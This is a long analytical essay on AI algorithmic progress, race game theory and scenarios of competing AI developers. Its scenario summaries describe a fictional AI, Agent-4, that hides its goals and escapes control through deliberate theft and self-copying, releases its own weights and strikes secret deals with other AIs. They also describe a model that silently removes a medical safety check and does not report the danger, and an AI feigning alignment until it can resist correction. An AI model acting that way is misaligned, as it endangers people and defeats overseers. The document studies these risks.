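| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6× | 2× to 50× | 3.9 years |
| Ho's overall guess, 2026 | 10× | 2× to 50× | 3.0 years |
| Scher's overall guess, 2025 | 20× | 2× to 200× | 2.3 years |

On these figures, a published breakthrough that cut the computing power needed by a factor of a thousand would deliver about two to six years of ordinary progress at once. Even this estimate is uncertain because the ranges are so wide.

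Part of the disagreement is about what the researchers measure. Scher measures how fast the compute needed to match an existing level of ability falls. One way of averaging his trends gives about 60× a year, and the median trend is 16×. A commenter under the post objected that the high figure depends mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have used a huge amount of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so the next models to reach the same level were bound to look far more efficient. Such a drop in compute matters for a developer trying to catch up with a wasteful leader, but it is much weaker evidence of how fast the best methods improve.

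Good data are also scarce. Companies often don't disclose how much compute they used, and models soon get nearly perfect scores on the tests. Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4 with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold saving were repeated every month, it would reach 5^12, or 244 million times, in a year. The statistical methods that avoid such results require other assumptions. Ho's 2024 study assumed that every laboratory had equally good software at any given time, an assumption he now calls clearly false. One critic has calculated that the true rate could be as much as nine times slower.

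Many estimates also count better training data as part of the gain. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared how much training recipes and data had each contributed, using a public recipe and public data from each year between 2019 and 2025. In their small-scale tests, most of the improvement came from the data. Distillation can also save a lot of compute. In an early case, a distilled model kept 97% of the original's capabilities using 3% of its training compute, though someone had to train the original first.

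A paper on a breakthrough gives its readers the algorithm, but usually not the data or a stronger model to copy. If a laboratory reports a thousandfold reduction in computing power, part of it may come from data or a model that its readers don't have.

### Savings that appear only at large scale

A new method may also save little computing power on small models and a great deal on large ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found signs that language models improved this way (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 2025). They trained small models with later improvements removed to see how much computing power each improvement had saved. They also compared the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the older LSTM network at several sizes, and found that the Transformer's advantage grew as the models got bigger.

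They then extended the trend to the size of training runs in 2023, about 10^22 FLOP. At that scale, better algorithms had made training about 3,360 times as efficient as it was with an LSTM. At 10^16 FLOP, the gain was perhaps 20 times. The switch to Transformers and a correction in how developers divide compute between a bigger model and more data made up 88% of the gain at the larger scale, measured logarithmically. The other improvements they tested added little.

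Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress in algorithms has helped developers with large budgets more than those with small ones. Neil Thompson, a co-author, had also worked on Ho's 2024 study. MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, CSAIL, quoted him then as saying that each year unattainable levels of AI performance "become accessible to more users". Both statements can be true, because the first is about the performance effect and the second is about the access effect.

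A new method that favours big developers can still let many more developers train a dangerous AI, as long as they have a moderate amount of compute. Suppose the method makes compute go 10 times as far for someone with one card, 1,000 times as far for someone with 1,000 cards, and 100,000 times as far for someone with a million. Their monthly compute is then equivalent to 10^21, 10^26 and 10^31 FLOP under the old method. The developer with a million cards is further ahead than before, and the person with one card is still far from being able to train the dangerous AI. But the owner of 1,000 cards can now train it, which used to take a million cards.

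Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives another estimate of how much past progress depended on growing compute. Between 2017 and 2025, algorithms became about 21,400 times as efficient if the comparison follows the actual growth in compute, but only 155 times if compute stays at 10^18 FLOP. Forethought thinks the true dependence on scale may be stronger, because later studies found that the gain from another big improvement, which Gundlach and colleagues had counted as a constant doubling, also grows with compute. The strength of this dependence affects whether limits on chips could slow the spread of a method after publication.

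The evidence for all this is weaker than the precise numbers make it seem. Epoch AI notes that the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and below 10^17 for the LSTMs, while the paper extended some results to 10^23. The paper did not test better data experimentally, and it left out the reinforcement learning that produced reasoning models. Ho still finds the basic idea plausible, partly because other researchers have seen some designs improve faster with size than others.

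Byrnes used this study in a February 2026 post, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. He estimates that, apart from the Transformer and the correction about data, better learning algorithms have made training less than 10 times as efficient since 2018. He checks this estimate against nanochat, a small model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of tests. Training nanochat costs $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019, a 600-fold saving. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6, better learning algorithms for 5, software better fitted to the chips for 2.5, and better data for 8.

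Byrnes takes this as weak support for his side of the argument with Greenblatt. If researchers get close to the best possible efficiency soon after finding a new kind of algorithm, the stage in which only giant clusters can run it should be short. A commenter objected that the field has produced more than 40 improvements and that Gundlach and colleagues tested only six. Byrnes also admits that he has never trained a language model.

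Another commenter on the post drew nearly the opposite lesson. If better software gives only modest gains until someone adds a lot of compute, AI that improves its own software should soon run into a limit, and takeoff should be slower. But the commenter is thinking about improvements to the present kind of AI, while Byrnes expects a new kind that needs little data or compute from the start. The history of language models is decent evidence about the present kind, but it can't show how efficient an undiscovered algorithm would be.

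Dependence on scale would also affect who finds out whether a published method works. Gundlach and colleagues warn that an important improvement can look modest in small experiments, or even make small models worse. Conversely, Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". A university group could therefore publish a real breakthrough without knowing how good it is, or draw many developers to a method that fails on big models. The owners of large clusters could test either method at scale within weeks or months, but they would have little reason to publish the results.

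## Do more competitors mean less caution?

If a published method cuts the cost of training a dangerous AI from $2 billion to $2 million, a developer that stops to make its system safe may have hundreds of rivals that keep going. Researchers study this problem with game theory. They write down what each competitor wants and can do, then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no competitor can do better by changing only its own choice. In most of these models, a crowded race makes everyone less careful, but real developers may not meet the models' assumptions.

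### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ with every value equally likely. It then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

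Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, so μ measures how much ability matters compared with carelessness. If μ is 4, the range of ability is four times the most a team can gain by dropping precautions. If μ is 1, the weakest possible team can match the strongest team's score if it takes no precautions and the strongest takes them all.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

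Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by a gap Δ. To overtake, the second team must choose a safety level more than Δ below the leader's, so its chance of success is at best just under s − Δ. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability s, which is worth s(1 − e) to the second team. Undercutting the leader therefore pays if

s − Δ > s(1 − e), or more simply es > Δ

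The leader can prevent this by keeping its own safety level low enough that undercutting no longer pays. The highest level that works is

s = min(1, Δ/e)

For example, suppose e is 1 and the gap is 0.3. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the second team could overtake it by choosing a level just under 0.2. The second team would then have almost a 20% chance of success, which it prefers to the leader's victory. So the leader lowers its safety level to 0.3 and accepts a 70% chance of disaster. If e were 0.5, the leader could choose a level of 0.6.

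More teams make the race more dangerous because they shrink the gap. With n teams, the average gap between the best two is μ/(n + 1). When μ and e are both 1, the leader's safety level equals the gap, so the average risk of disaster is 1 − 1/(n + 1), or n/(n + 1). When μ is larger than e, some leaders are far enough ahead to be completely safe, and the average risk is

1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) + (μ − e)^(n+1) / (e(n + 1)μ^n)

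Armstrong and colleagues also consider the case where no team knows any capability, including its own. All n teams then choose the same safety level s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If a team cuts safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more to it than losing. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team wins, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain equals the loss when s = μ/(en). If that number is above 1, the teams choose complete safety.

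Armstrong and colleagues show their results as graphs. The percentages below are arithmetic from their formulas, with e = 1.

| Spread of ability | Teams | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 4 | 2 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| μ = 4 | 5 | 20% | 33% | 45% |
| μ = 4 | 20 | 80% | 81% | 81% |
| μ = 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
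| μ = 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| μ = 1 | 20 | 95% | 95% | 95% |

These results show whether the risk rises or falls and what affects it most. They aren't forecasts, because nobody has measured μ or e for real AI developers.

### What publication would change

Publishing a cheap method increases the number of teams in the race. In the model, each extra team adds risk if teams know everyone's capabilities or don't even know their own. If each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can make the race safer, but only when capability matters a lot. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely wins against many others. For example, when μ (the importance of capability) is 6 and e (the enmity between teams) is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 2.1% to 0.5%.

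This offers little comfort, because in the model only the first AI can cause a disaster. After a real breakthrough, the weaker and more careless teams could finish their systems a few months after the winner. A careful winner would then protect people only if it could stop those teams or defend against what they built, the problem Bergal raised in her variant of the scenario.

Publication may also shrink μ, because everyone starts from the same method and the remaining differences in skill matter less. A smaller μ raises the risk under all three information conditions. But some methods save far more compute on large models than on small ones, and publishing one of those could widen the spread of ability instead. The owner of the biggest cluster might then have a large enough lead to be careful, even if many small teams had read the paper.

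Developers would probably also know more about their rivals' abilities, since anyone who knows the method can estimate them fairly well from a rival's chips and staff. With two teams and μ at 4, full knowledge of every team's ability raises the risk from zero to 23%. With twenty teams, it raises the risk by only about one percentage point, so secrecy about who is ahead would hardly reduce the risk in a crowded race.

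Publication might reduce enmity, since Armstrong and colleagues list sharing discoveries among the ways to build trust. Halving enmity (e) from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk from 23% to 12% for two teams with μ at 4, but only from 95% to 90% for twenty teams with μ at 1. One publication would have to create a great deal of goodwill to make up for eighteen new competitors.

### Racing compared with a common rule

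In Armstrong's model, teams choose their precautions once. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) instead models how fast laboratories choose to go. Several laboratories decide how much of their compute to use for making AI more capable as it advances from automating programming to surpassing the best human experts. Going slower gives safety researchers more time to learn. Arriving early improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any one laboratory would wipe out the future profits of all of them.

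Let V be the amount by which one more month of delay lowers the total hazard. If a common rule sets the same speed for everyone, the laboratories do best to accept the extra month as long as V is at least r, the monthly rate at which they discount later profits. A laboratory that chooses alone accepts it only if

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of laboratories, κ is how strongly an early arrival improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything they stand to gain. The first term is Nr because each laboratory counts only 1/N of the danger that its own speed adds. The second is there because a laboratory that delays gives its N − 1 rivals a better chance at the prize. With three laboratories and Gan's numbers, a month of delay has to lower the hazard by 8.3% before a racing laboratory accepts it, compared with 0.25% under a common rule.

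Gan starts from an AI Futures Project example in which three companies at full speed finish in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. Under a shared rule, they would take 69 months and the probability would fall to 6%. With two companies racing instead of three, the probability is 53%. With four or five, it is 81%, and each company puts 95% of its compute into research, the most the model allows.

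The exact figures aren't very reliable. Gan chose κ so that three laboratories would spend half their compute on research, so the fast race is an assumption of the model rather than a finding. He also tried a lower danger, with a 25% probability of catastrophe at full speed, and a common rule then reduced the probability to 3.8%. Coordination still helped in that case, but much less. The common rule is also chosen only to suit the laboratories. Gan doesn't count the harm to anyone else, which would be a reason to go even slower.

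In Gan's model, each added laboratory brings its own compute, but the industry's total danger at any given speed stays the same. This assumption favors a crowded field. If each newcomer adds its own danger instead, laboratories can end up racing less hard, but total risk still rises with the number of laboratories in every case he calculated, up to five laboratories.

Requiring more safety work helps less than one might expect. If every laboratory must spend 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5%, the race feels less dangerous, and they raise capability research from 50% to 75% of compute. The risk falls from 75% to 54%. One careful laboratory can't do much alone either. If it slows to the pace of the common rule, its two rivals cut capability research from 50% to 35%, and the risk is still 57%. Gan doesn't expect the voluntary White House accord of September 2026 to slow the race, because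 each company still chooses its own speed.

One of his results seems to contradict the worry about publication. If every laboratory published all its capability findings immediately, they would slow to the coordinated pace. No laboratory could get ahead, so none could win the prize by moving faster. Each laboratory's research would also advance a shared frontier, so each would weigh the whole danger against its own gain.

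But this holds only if developers keep publishing. After a single breakthrough became public, they would start level but have strong reason to keep their own improvements secret, and the race would resume. Gan notes that real releases also come late and reach foreign rivals, whom he leaves out of his analysis. He also assumes a fixed group of laboratories, whereas a published breakthrough would bring in new ones. His work therefore supports a standing agreement to share everything more than it supports putting one paper online.

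In Gan's model, newcomers bring more chips into the race. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, instead consider more firms sharing the same total resources, with each firm dividing its share between speed and safety. They show that as the number of firms grows, a larger part of the total goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to end in disaster if it arrives. Real newcomers would probably add some resources and compete for others, because they could use idle computers but would also need scarce data-centre chips. More competitors mean less caution in both models, so the result depends a little less on one way of setting up the problem.

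They also find a critical market size. Firms in markets below this size expect to gain from reaching AGI, while firms in larger markets expect AGI to leave them worse off but race anyway, because stopping alone would not save them. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can raise or lower the chance of a bad outcome, depending on whether the market is above or below the critical size. Mergers, limits on resources and a cautious public competitor can each help under some conditions, but none is a safe recommendation for every market.

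### When firms would rather stop

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by going ahead whatever the other does. A firm in that position would race even if it knew its rival had stopped. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, rejects this description. It begins with students who ask why anyone is still building such dangerous systems, and gives the usual answer, that AGI is an arms race. As an example of that answer, it quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who in 2024 called the hope for an international safety treaty "fanciful".

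*Racing to Ruin* (2026) models firms that earn more when their own technology is better and less when their rivals' technology is better, while the most advanced system creates a risk of disaster for everyone. If that risk is high compared with profits, a firm wants to stop if its rivals stop and to continue if they continue. Such firms can stop without anyone changing their aims, but they need to know what the others are doing. When they can't observe this well, the game becomes a war of attrition, in which each firm holds out in the hope that the others will give up first.

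*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines a proposal that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made in September 2026 to slow AI development so that safety research could catch up. In its model, two firms choose a speed at every moment, from a complete pause to a full race, while safety also advances. There is no danger until one of them goes beyond what current safety methods can handle. After that, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. The danger grows the further development goes past that limit, but each further step adds no more danger than the last and may add less.

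If the danger is low, the firms in the model race, and no equilibrium has firms that start level at the edge of safety pacing themselves together permanently. More worryingly, level firms pause if they are only a little beyond the edge but race if they are far beyond it, probably because going further adds little to the danger they already face. Ordinary progress might give such firms a chance to stop near the edge, but a sudden public breakthrough could carry all of them far past it within months, where they would have less reason to stop.

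Gan attributes the model to Fudenberg and Koh and reports that it also shows hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain. Armstrong and colleagues found a seemingly opposite result, with teams taking more risks when they knew more about one another. The difference is whether the teams can cooperate. If they can't, knowing that a rival is close only gives a team a reason to cut corners, but teams trying to slow down together can use the same knowledge to check that nobody is cheating. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that secrecy can make agreements harder to reach.

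After publication, a developer who wanted to stop would have to know that hundreds of others had stopped. Both models are about a few visible firms, so they apply better to the largest companies than to a group using rented chips under another name.

### When a safety rule does harm

Evolutionary models assume that firms copy whoever is doing well rather than calculate their best choice. Han, Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts used such a model in *To Regulate or Not* (2020) and found that safety rules help only under certain conditions. In their model, firms that ignore safety tend to win short races, sometimes harming society. But if the danger is small, everyone can gain from moving fast, and a rule that slows them all down leaves them worse off. In long races, under some conditions, encouraging risk would even do more good than requiring caution.

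*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) describes an experiment based on this model, in which pairs of people played two companies in a technological race. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 point. If both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the Safe player earned 0.6.

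The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round, so a typical race took about nine. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and players who tied got 50 each. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum that the researchers set at 10%, 60% or 90%.

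In a nine-round race, two players who always choose Safe tie, and each earns 50 + 9 = 59 points. Two who always choose Unsafe would each earn 50 + 18 = 68 if all went well. With a maximum risk of 10%, they would average 61.2 points, so a rule requiring Safe would lower each player's average by about 2 points. With a maximum risk of 60%, they would average only 27.2, and the rule would more than double that.

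This is a real argument against regulating every fast-moving technology. It is much weaker for the breakthrough in this scenario, where the harm would fall on many people besides the developers. Still, governments would have to judge how dangerous the new method was before anyone had much experience with it, and a strict rule for a harmless method would have drawbacks.

### What people and language models did

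Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online, and their main analysis covers the 338 who got through the instructions and had complete enough data. Players chose Unsafe in 64% of their decisions when the maximum risk was 10%, and in 56% when it was either 60% or 90%, a fairly small difference. The researchers added the 10% version later. Before collecting data, they had predicted that people would be safer at 90% than at 60%, but they found no difference. They had also expected people's taste for risk, measured by a choice of gambles in a separate task, to influence how often they chose Unsafe, but the data didn't support this either.

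A 90% maximum risk may have deterred so few people because the rules can let a player win while taking only part of that risk. Against a rival who always chooses Safe, one Unsafe choice is enough, because the prize goes to whoever is ahead by even half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, that choice carries a 10% chance of a setback. The player would earn about 99 points on average, compared with 59 if both players always chose Safe.

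The researchers then looked for other patterns, and findings made this way are weaker evidence than a successful prediction. The clearest pattern was imitation. When a player had just chosen Safe, their odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if they had seen the opponent choose Unsafe. This doesn't prove that one choice caused the next, because each round's choices depend on everything that came before.

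The evidence for the effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26%. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the researchers left out the player's first move. If the player had just chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe, being ahead went with slightly more risk-taking. Every race had two players, so the experiment can't show how adding competitors would affect risk-taking. It also had no version without a rival, so it can't show how much of the risk-taking came from competition.

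The evolutionary model didn't do well as a forecast of these players. At its reference setting, it predicts Unsafe play of 99% and 98% at the two lower risk levels, then a collapse to 2% at the highest. The version that fits the data best assumes that players hardly learn from success. In the model, the chance that a player copies another strategy is

1 / (1 + exp(−β × the difference in earnings))

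and the best fit sets β at 0.01. A strategy that earns 30 points more would then be copied 57% of the time, which is barely better than tossing a coin. With this much randomness, a good fit says little about why people chose as they did.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) repeated the game with language models as players and added races between three, four and five firms, the closest thing to a direct test of group size. Two small OpenAI models played these added races, making 6,120 decisions in 180 races. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three firms, 27% with four and 22% with five. GPT-5.4-nano chose it 84%, 87% and 84% of the time.

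Neither model became steadily more reckless as firms joined. The choice of model mattered far more than the number of rivals. But Pham and colleagues warn that they couldn't isolate the effect of group size, because adding firms also changed the payoffs and made the instructions longer. They ran only ten races for each combination of model, risk level and group size.

The players may also not have understood the game well. The researchers tested a different model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. Telling a model to act as the boldest risk-taker rather than the most cautious one changed its play by 50 to 98 percentage points, whereas people's measured taste for risk had almost no connection with how they played. So these races can't show how human companies would behave, but they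 suggest that the instructions a developer gives its AI agents could matter more than how many rivals it has.

### Is it a race at all?

Most technologies aren't races in the sense used in these models. Several companies can sell cars or medicines at the same time, and a firm that arrives later with a better or cheaper product can do very well. Carelessness can also hurt the firm itself. An airline that skips maintenance to open a route a month earlier risks its planes, licence and customers, and opening the route first doesn't give it permanent control of that route.

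AI has followed this pattern so far. Google researchers published the Transformer in 2017, and OpenAI, Anthropic and many others built businesses on it. Open-weight developers have trailed the leaders by months without losing their users. If the next breakthrough is like the Transformer, a developer could spend three months on safety, lose some sales and still stay in business.

In the models, catastrophe is much less likely when the contest is less decisive, meaning that a lead does less to determine who wins the prize. In Gan's main case, a laboratory that is a year ahead of two level rivals wins only 55% of the time, and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. That probability falls to 49% if the contest is half as decisive and rises to 81% if it is twice as decisive. If arriving early gave no advantage in winning the prize, the laboratories would slow almost to a stop, and the probability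 would be 12%.

AGI may be an exception to the pattern if the first developer can use it to stay ahead permanently. Even if that isn't possible, developers will cut corners if enough of them believe that the first to finish will take everything. Some of the research that Fernández Domingos and Han draw on argues that talk of a race can itself undermine cooperation on safety.

Another assumption in the models is that safety slows developers down. In a discussion of Armstrong's paper titled *AI arms race*, a reader suggested that teams may need some kinds of safety to be effective in the real world. That is surely true of ordinary reliability, because customers won't pay for an AI that ignores instructions or deletes their files. Competition therefore rewards developers for fixing these faults. It rewards them much less for preventing failures that customers never see, such as an AI that behaves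 well until it is strong enough to resist correction. A race would probably reduce research on these hidden dangers without reducing work on reliability.

It is harder to tell whether developers fear disaster enough to slow down. The teams in Armstrong's model do fear it, but at e = 1 they think a rival's victory is just as bad. If they thought a rival's victory was only a tenth as bad as a disaster (e = 0.1), the risk for twenty teams with μ = 4 would drop from 81% to 21%. The number of competitors would still matter, since the risk with five such teams would be only 6%. But fear of the technology, or some trust in the other teams, would reduce the risk more than removing most of the competitors would.

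However, in Armstrong's model all teams have the same level of enmity, and in Gan's all laboratories agree on how dangerous the technology is. Real developers differ on both, and a few may be reckless even without a race. As in the earlier example of actors who each have a 1% chance of building a misaligned AGI, the more developers there are, the more likely it is that one goes ahead despite the danger, even if none of them responds to competition.

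## What would the race look like, and would one developer pull ahead?

The models of racing keep the number of competitors fixed until someone wins. In a real race, companies could merge, a government could take them over, or one developer could get so far ahead that the rest no longer mattered. Nobody has seen such a race, so the evidence comes from written scenarios, role-playing games and simple models of conflict, whose results depend heavily on their designers' assumptions.

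### Three companies one month apart

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a story by the AI Futures Project, follows a close race between rival companies month by month. At the start of 2027, the fictional company OpenBrain is about a month ahead of two American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs. DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, is more than six months behind.

Chinese hackers close much of that gap by stealing the weights of OpenBrain's model Agent-2. OpenBrain then makes its next model more efficient by letting it reason in a form that people can't read, and NeuroMorph copies the idea. Elaris holds back because unreadable reasoning makes bad behaviour harder to catch, and it falls further behind. By August it has adopted the technique too, after NeuroMorph's research helped it avoid the bad behaviour it had seen earlier.

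The companies also race to sell their models, since they need money for more data centres. A hospital network uses NeuroMorph's model to update the software that dispenses medicine. The model removes a safety check to make the software faster, and four patients die. NeuroMorph discovers that the model had detected the danger but not reported it. After the deaths and widespread job losses, protests break out in several states. NeuroMorph raises the share of its compute used for safety from 4% to 9%, while OpenBrain, which is still ahead, uses 3%.

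In September, OpenBrain builds Agent-4, which does AI research better than any person and has goals of its own. Agent-4 expects its developers to discover those goals, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy, and DeepCent's own misaligned AI starts working with it. In October, a leaked memo about Agent-4 causes an uproar. NeuroMorph and Elaris merge, and the US government orders Agent-4 and Elaris's model to test each other. The results are unclear, but the government shuts Agent-4 down and then makes OpenBrain sell most of its computing power to Elaris. Ten months after the story begins, the three American competitors have effectively become one company.

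The event most like a publication comes in November, when Agent-4, which has copied itself to small data centres around the world, posts its own weights all over the internet. More than a dozen countries, including Russia, India and Brazil, start using it. The United States offers a share of its AI compute to governments that let American inspectors into their large data centres. Iran attacks an Elaris data centre with drones, and Russia and China warn that further AI progress could justify a nuclear response.

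Agent-4 and DeepCent's AI put their chance of taking over the world at only 10%, and they expect the United States to overtake them soon because it has far more compute, so they bargain with Elaris's AI. Under their secret deal, Agent-4 and DeepCent's AI will get three-quarters of outer space, and the three AIs will design a new one, Consensus-1, to enforce both the deal and a public arms-control treaty. Countries switch off about 90% of the world's AI compute until factories can make enough chips that run only Consensus-1. By the end of 2028, the race between four developers has given way to a single AI that enforces the rules for everybody.

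Kokotajlo, who helped with the story, finds this sequence a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic. The main author says the treaty could also have broken down into a world war, and that he chose the version in which it holds largely because it was easier to work out. He first tried an ending without Consensus-1, then one in which it enforced a treaty that protected the interests of many nations. Both ran into problems, though he admits this may only show a lack of imagination. One reader doubted the earlier public reaction to four hospital deaths. He thought people would forget them within days, and guessed that an AI would have to kill about 10,000 people to change politics that much. If he is right, the merger and the shutdown might never happen, and the three companies would keep racing.

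### Other scenarios

*The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, contains five scenarios with two endings each. Its two main assumptions vary: whether AI research done by AI leads to rapid progress or progress levels off, and whether one actor dominates development or many compete. The table compares three of the endings with the AI Futures Project's story and Byrnes's forecast.

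| Scenario | How others get the capability | What follows | Who holds power at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Hackers steal a model, which later posts its own weights online | Companies merge, countries come close to war, and AIs bargain | One AI that enforces a deal between three others |
| Centre for Future Generations, "Decentralised mayhem" | Rivals hire the inventor's researchers, and one releases a similar model's weights | Criminals use the model for a wave of cyberattacks | Governments that ban large open-weight models, and companies that sell protection |
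| Centre for Future Generations, "Multipolar world" | China steals American model weights | China blockades Taiwan, and a nuclear standoff leads to a truce | Three blocs, led by the US, China and the EU |
| Centre for Future Generations, "Loss of control" | American and Chinese companies release strong open-weight models | Misaligned AIs gain control of key infrastructure, then negotiate | One AI that the others build to replace them |
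| *Foom & Doom 1* | Researchers publish early, small-scale work | Someone reaches superintelligence before the new AI has any real use | Probably one AI |

None of the first four begins with a published method. "Decentralised mayhem" comes closest, because a new training approach spreads even though its inventor tries to keep it to itself. A company called FrontierAI combines the approach with a training run using five times as much compute as any public model. Four months later, an open-weight developer has a system that rivals FrontierAI's. DeepSeek took about as long to follow o1, so this part of the story fits the recent record. But the rival also needs a great deal of compute, and the hackers who later misuse its model don't have to train their own.

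Byrnes's forecast in *Foom & Doom 1* fits a published breakthrough better because it starts from open research and cheap training. Unusually, he expects that hardly anyone would use the new AI before it became superintelligent. Developers would need few chips, so they wouldn't need customers to pay for more. An engineer would do better to spend a month on obvious improvements than on turning the current version into a product. Some developers might also wait because of safety or ethical concerns, or to study what they had built.

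In that case, the public would see none of the hospital deaths or job losses that push governments to act in the AI Futures Project's story. Companies would have no reason to merge, and governments would have no time to negotiate a treaty. A published breakthrough makes such a lack of warning less likely, because thousands of people would be trying out the method and some would want to sell whatever they had. But Byrnes also thinks takeoff would be much faster once people learned how the new AI worked, so a warning might leave very little time to act.

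Two of these scenarios end with misaligned AIs agreeing to build another AI to carry out their bargain. This similarity is only weak evidence that a real race would end this way, because the writers know each other's work. The Centre for Future Generations thanks Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland for advice, and the AI Futures Project thanks one of the centre's authors for feedback on its story.

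### Forty-three games

A scenario follows its writer's idea of what everyone would do, whereas players in a game can surprise one another. In Intelligence Rising, teams play governments, such as the United States and China, and technology companies, such as Google, Microsoft and Baidu. Each team tries to develop AI powerful enough to transform society. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours in total. Its data come from an expert's questioning of the three senior facilitators, who ran the games and co-wrote the paper.

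The games' facilitators often saw several teams reach the most powerful AI at the same time, which they describe as "winners take all rather than winner takes all". The winners usually fell into two blocs, because American companies tended to side with the United States and Chinese companies with China. When one bloc was about to win, the other often used military force to stop it from deploying its AI. Theft of model weights or secret algorithms was one of the most common events in the games, so a developer's lead in knowledge was hard to keep even when nobody published anything.

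Teams found it hard to cooperate and usually did so only when a government imposed it, by nationalising the companies or forming a partnership with them. Even after agreeing to slow down, teams struggled to trust one another, and deception was common. In their summary, Gruetzemacher and colleagues use words like "usually" and don't give the number of games in which teams cooperated, but they report that good outcomes almost always required coordination between actors with strong reasons to compete.

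The AI Futures Project runs its own exercises, and Kokotajlo says they quite often feature a sudden upheaval followed by a grand treaty. That sounds more hopeful than what has happened in Intelligence Rising. The difference may come from the rules or the players, so it is risky to estimate probabilities from either set of games.

The finding about several winners has the same weakness. If the rules let every team improve at a similar speed, teams will tend to finish at about the same time, whatever would happen in reality. The designers also built the game around a race, so it can't show whether real companies would start one. And the players have far less at stake than a president or a chief executive. The facilitators noticed that even American players had trouble switching quickly from a president of one party to a president of the other.

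CSER, the Cambridge research centre where the game began, writes in *Intelligence Rising* that one aim is to make very powerful AI and its risks "feel more plausible" to policy teams and students. This is a reasonable aim for teaching, but it makes the games less useful as a neutral test. The facilitators themselves became much more worried about a war over AI while running them. The games are better evidence of the problems people face in trying to reach an agreement, such as how to tell whether the other side is cheating.

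### What a month's lead is worth

In a story or a game, someone decides what the leader can do with its lead. A simple calculation shows why the speed of progress matters so much. If capability doubles every D weeks and a developer is L weeks ahead, its AI is better than the next developer's by a factor of

2^(L/D)

For round numbers, the table counts a month as four weeks.

| Lead | Capability doubles every 16 weeks | Every 4 weeks | Every week |
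|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 1.04 | 1.2 | 2 |
| 4 weeks | 1.2 | 2 | 16 |
| 16 weeks | 2 | 16 | 65,536 |

A developer with a one-month lead, like OpenBrain's, has an AI 1.2 times as capable as its rival's if capability doubles every four months, and 16 times as capable if it doubles every week. The rival is no slower or less skilled in the second case. Both developers go through the same stages, but they make so much more progress each month that the same lead produces a much larger gap in capability.

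The gap can also widen suddenly if progress speeds up partway through. Nick Bostrom gives an example, quoted by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein. Suppose a project needs a year to get from human-level AI to superintelligence. It takes nine months to reach the point where the AI does most of the work of improving itself, and three more to reach superintelligence. When the leading project finishes, a rival six months behind is still three months away from the nine-month point. If both had improved at a steady rate, the rival would have been halfway to superintelligence by then.

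These figures are easy to overinterpret. Nobody has a scale on which "16 times as capable" has a clear meaning, and an AI that solves 16 times as many research problems doesn't get 16 times as much electricity or factory space. A decisive strategic advantage also means being able to overcome all rivals together. If a leader faces a hundred rivals whose abilities simply add up, being 16 times as capable as each of them isn't enough. But their abilities might not add up. A hundred average chess players who discuss every move don't play like a world champion, and rival developers would be less willing to work together than the chess players.

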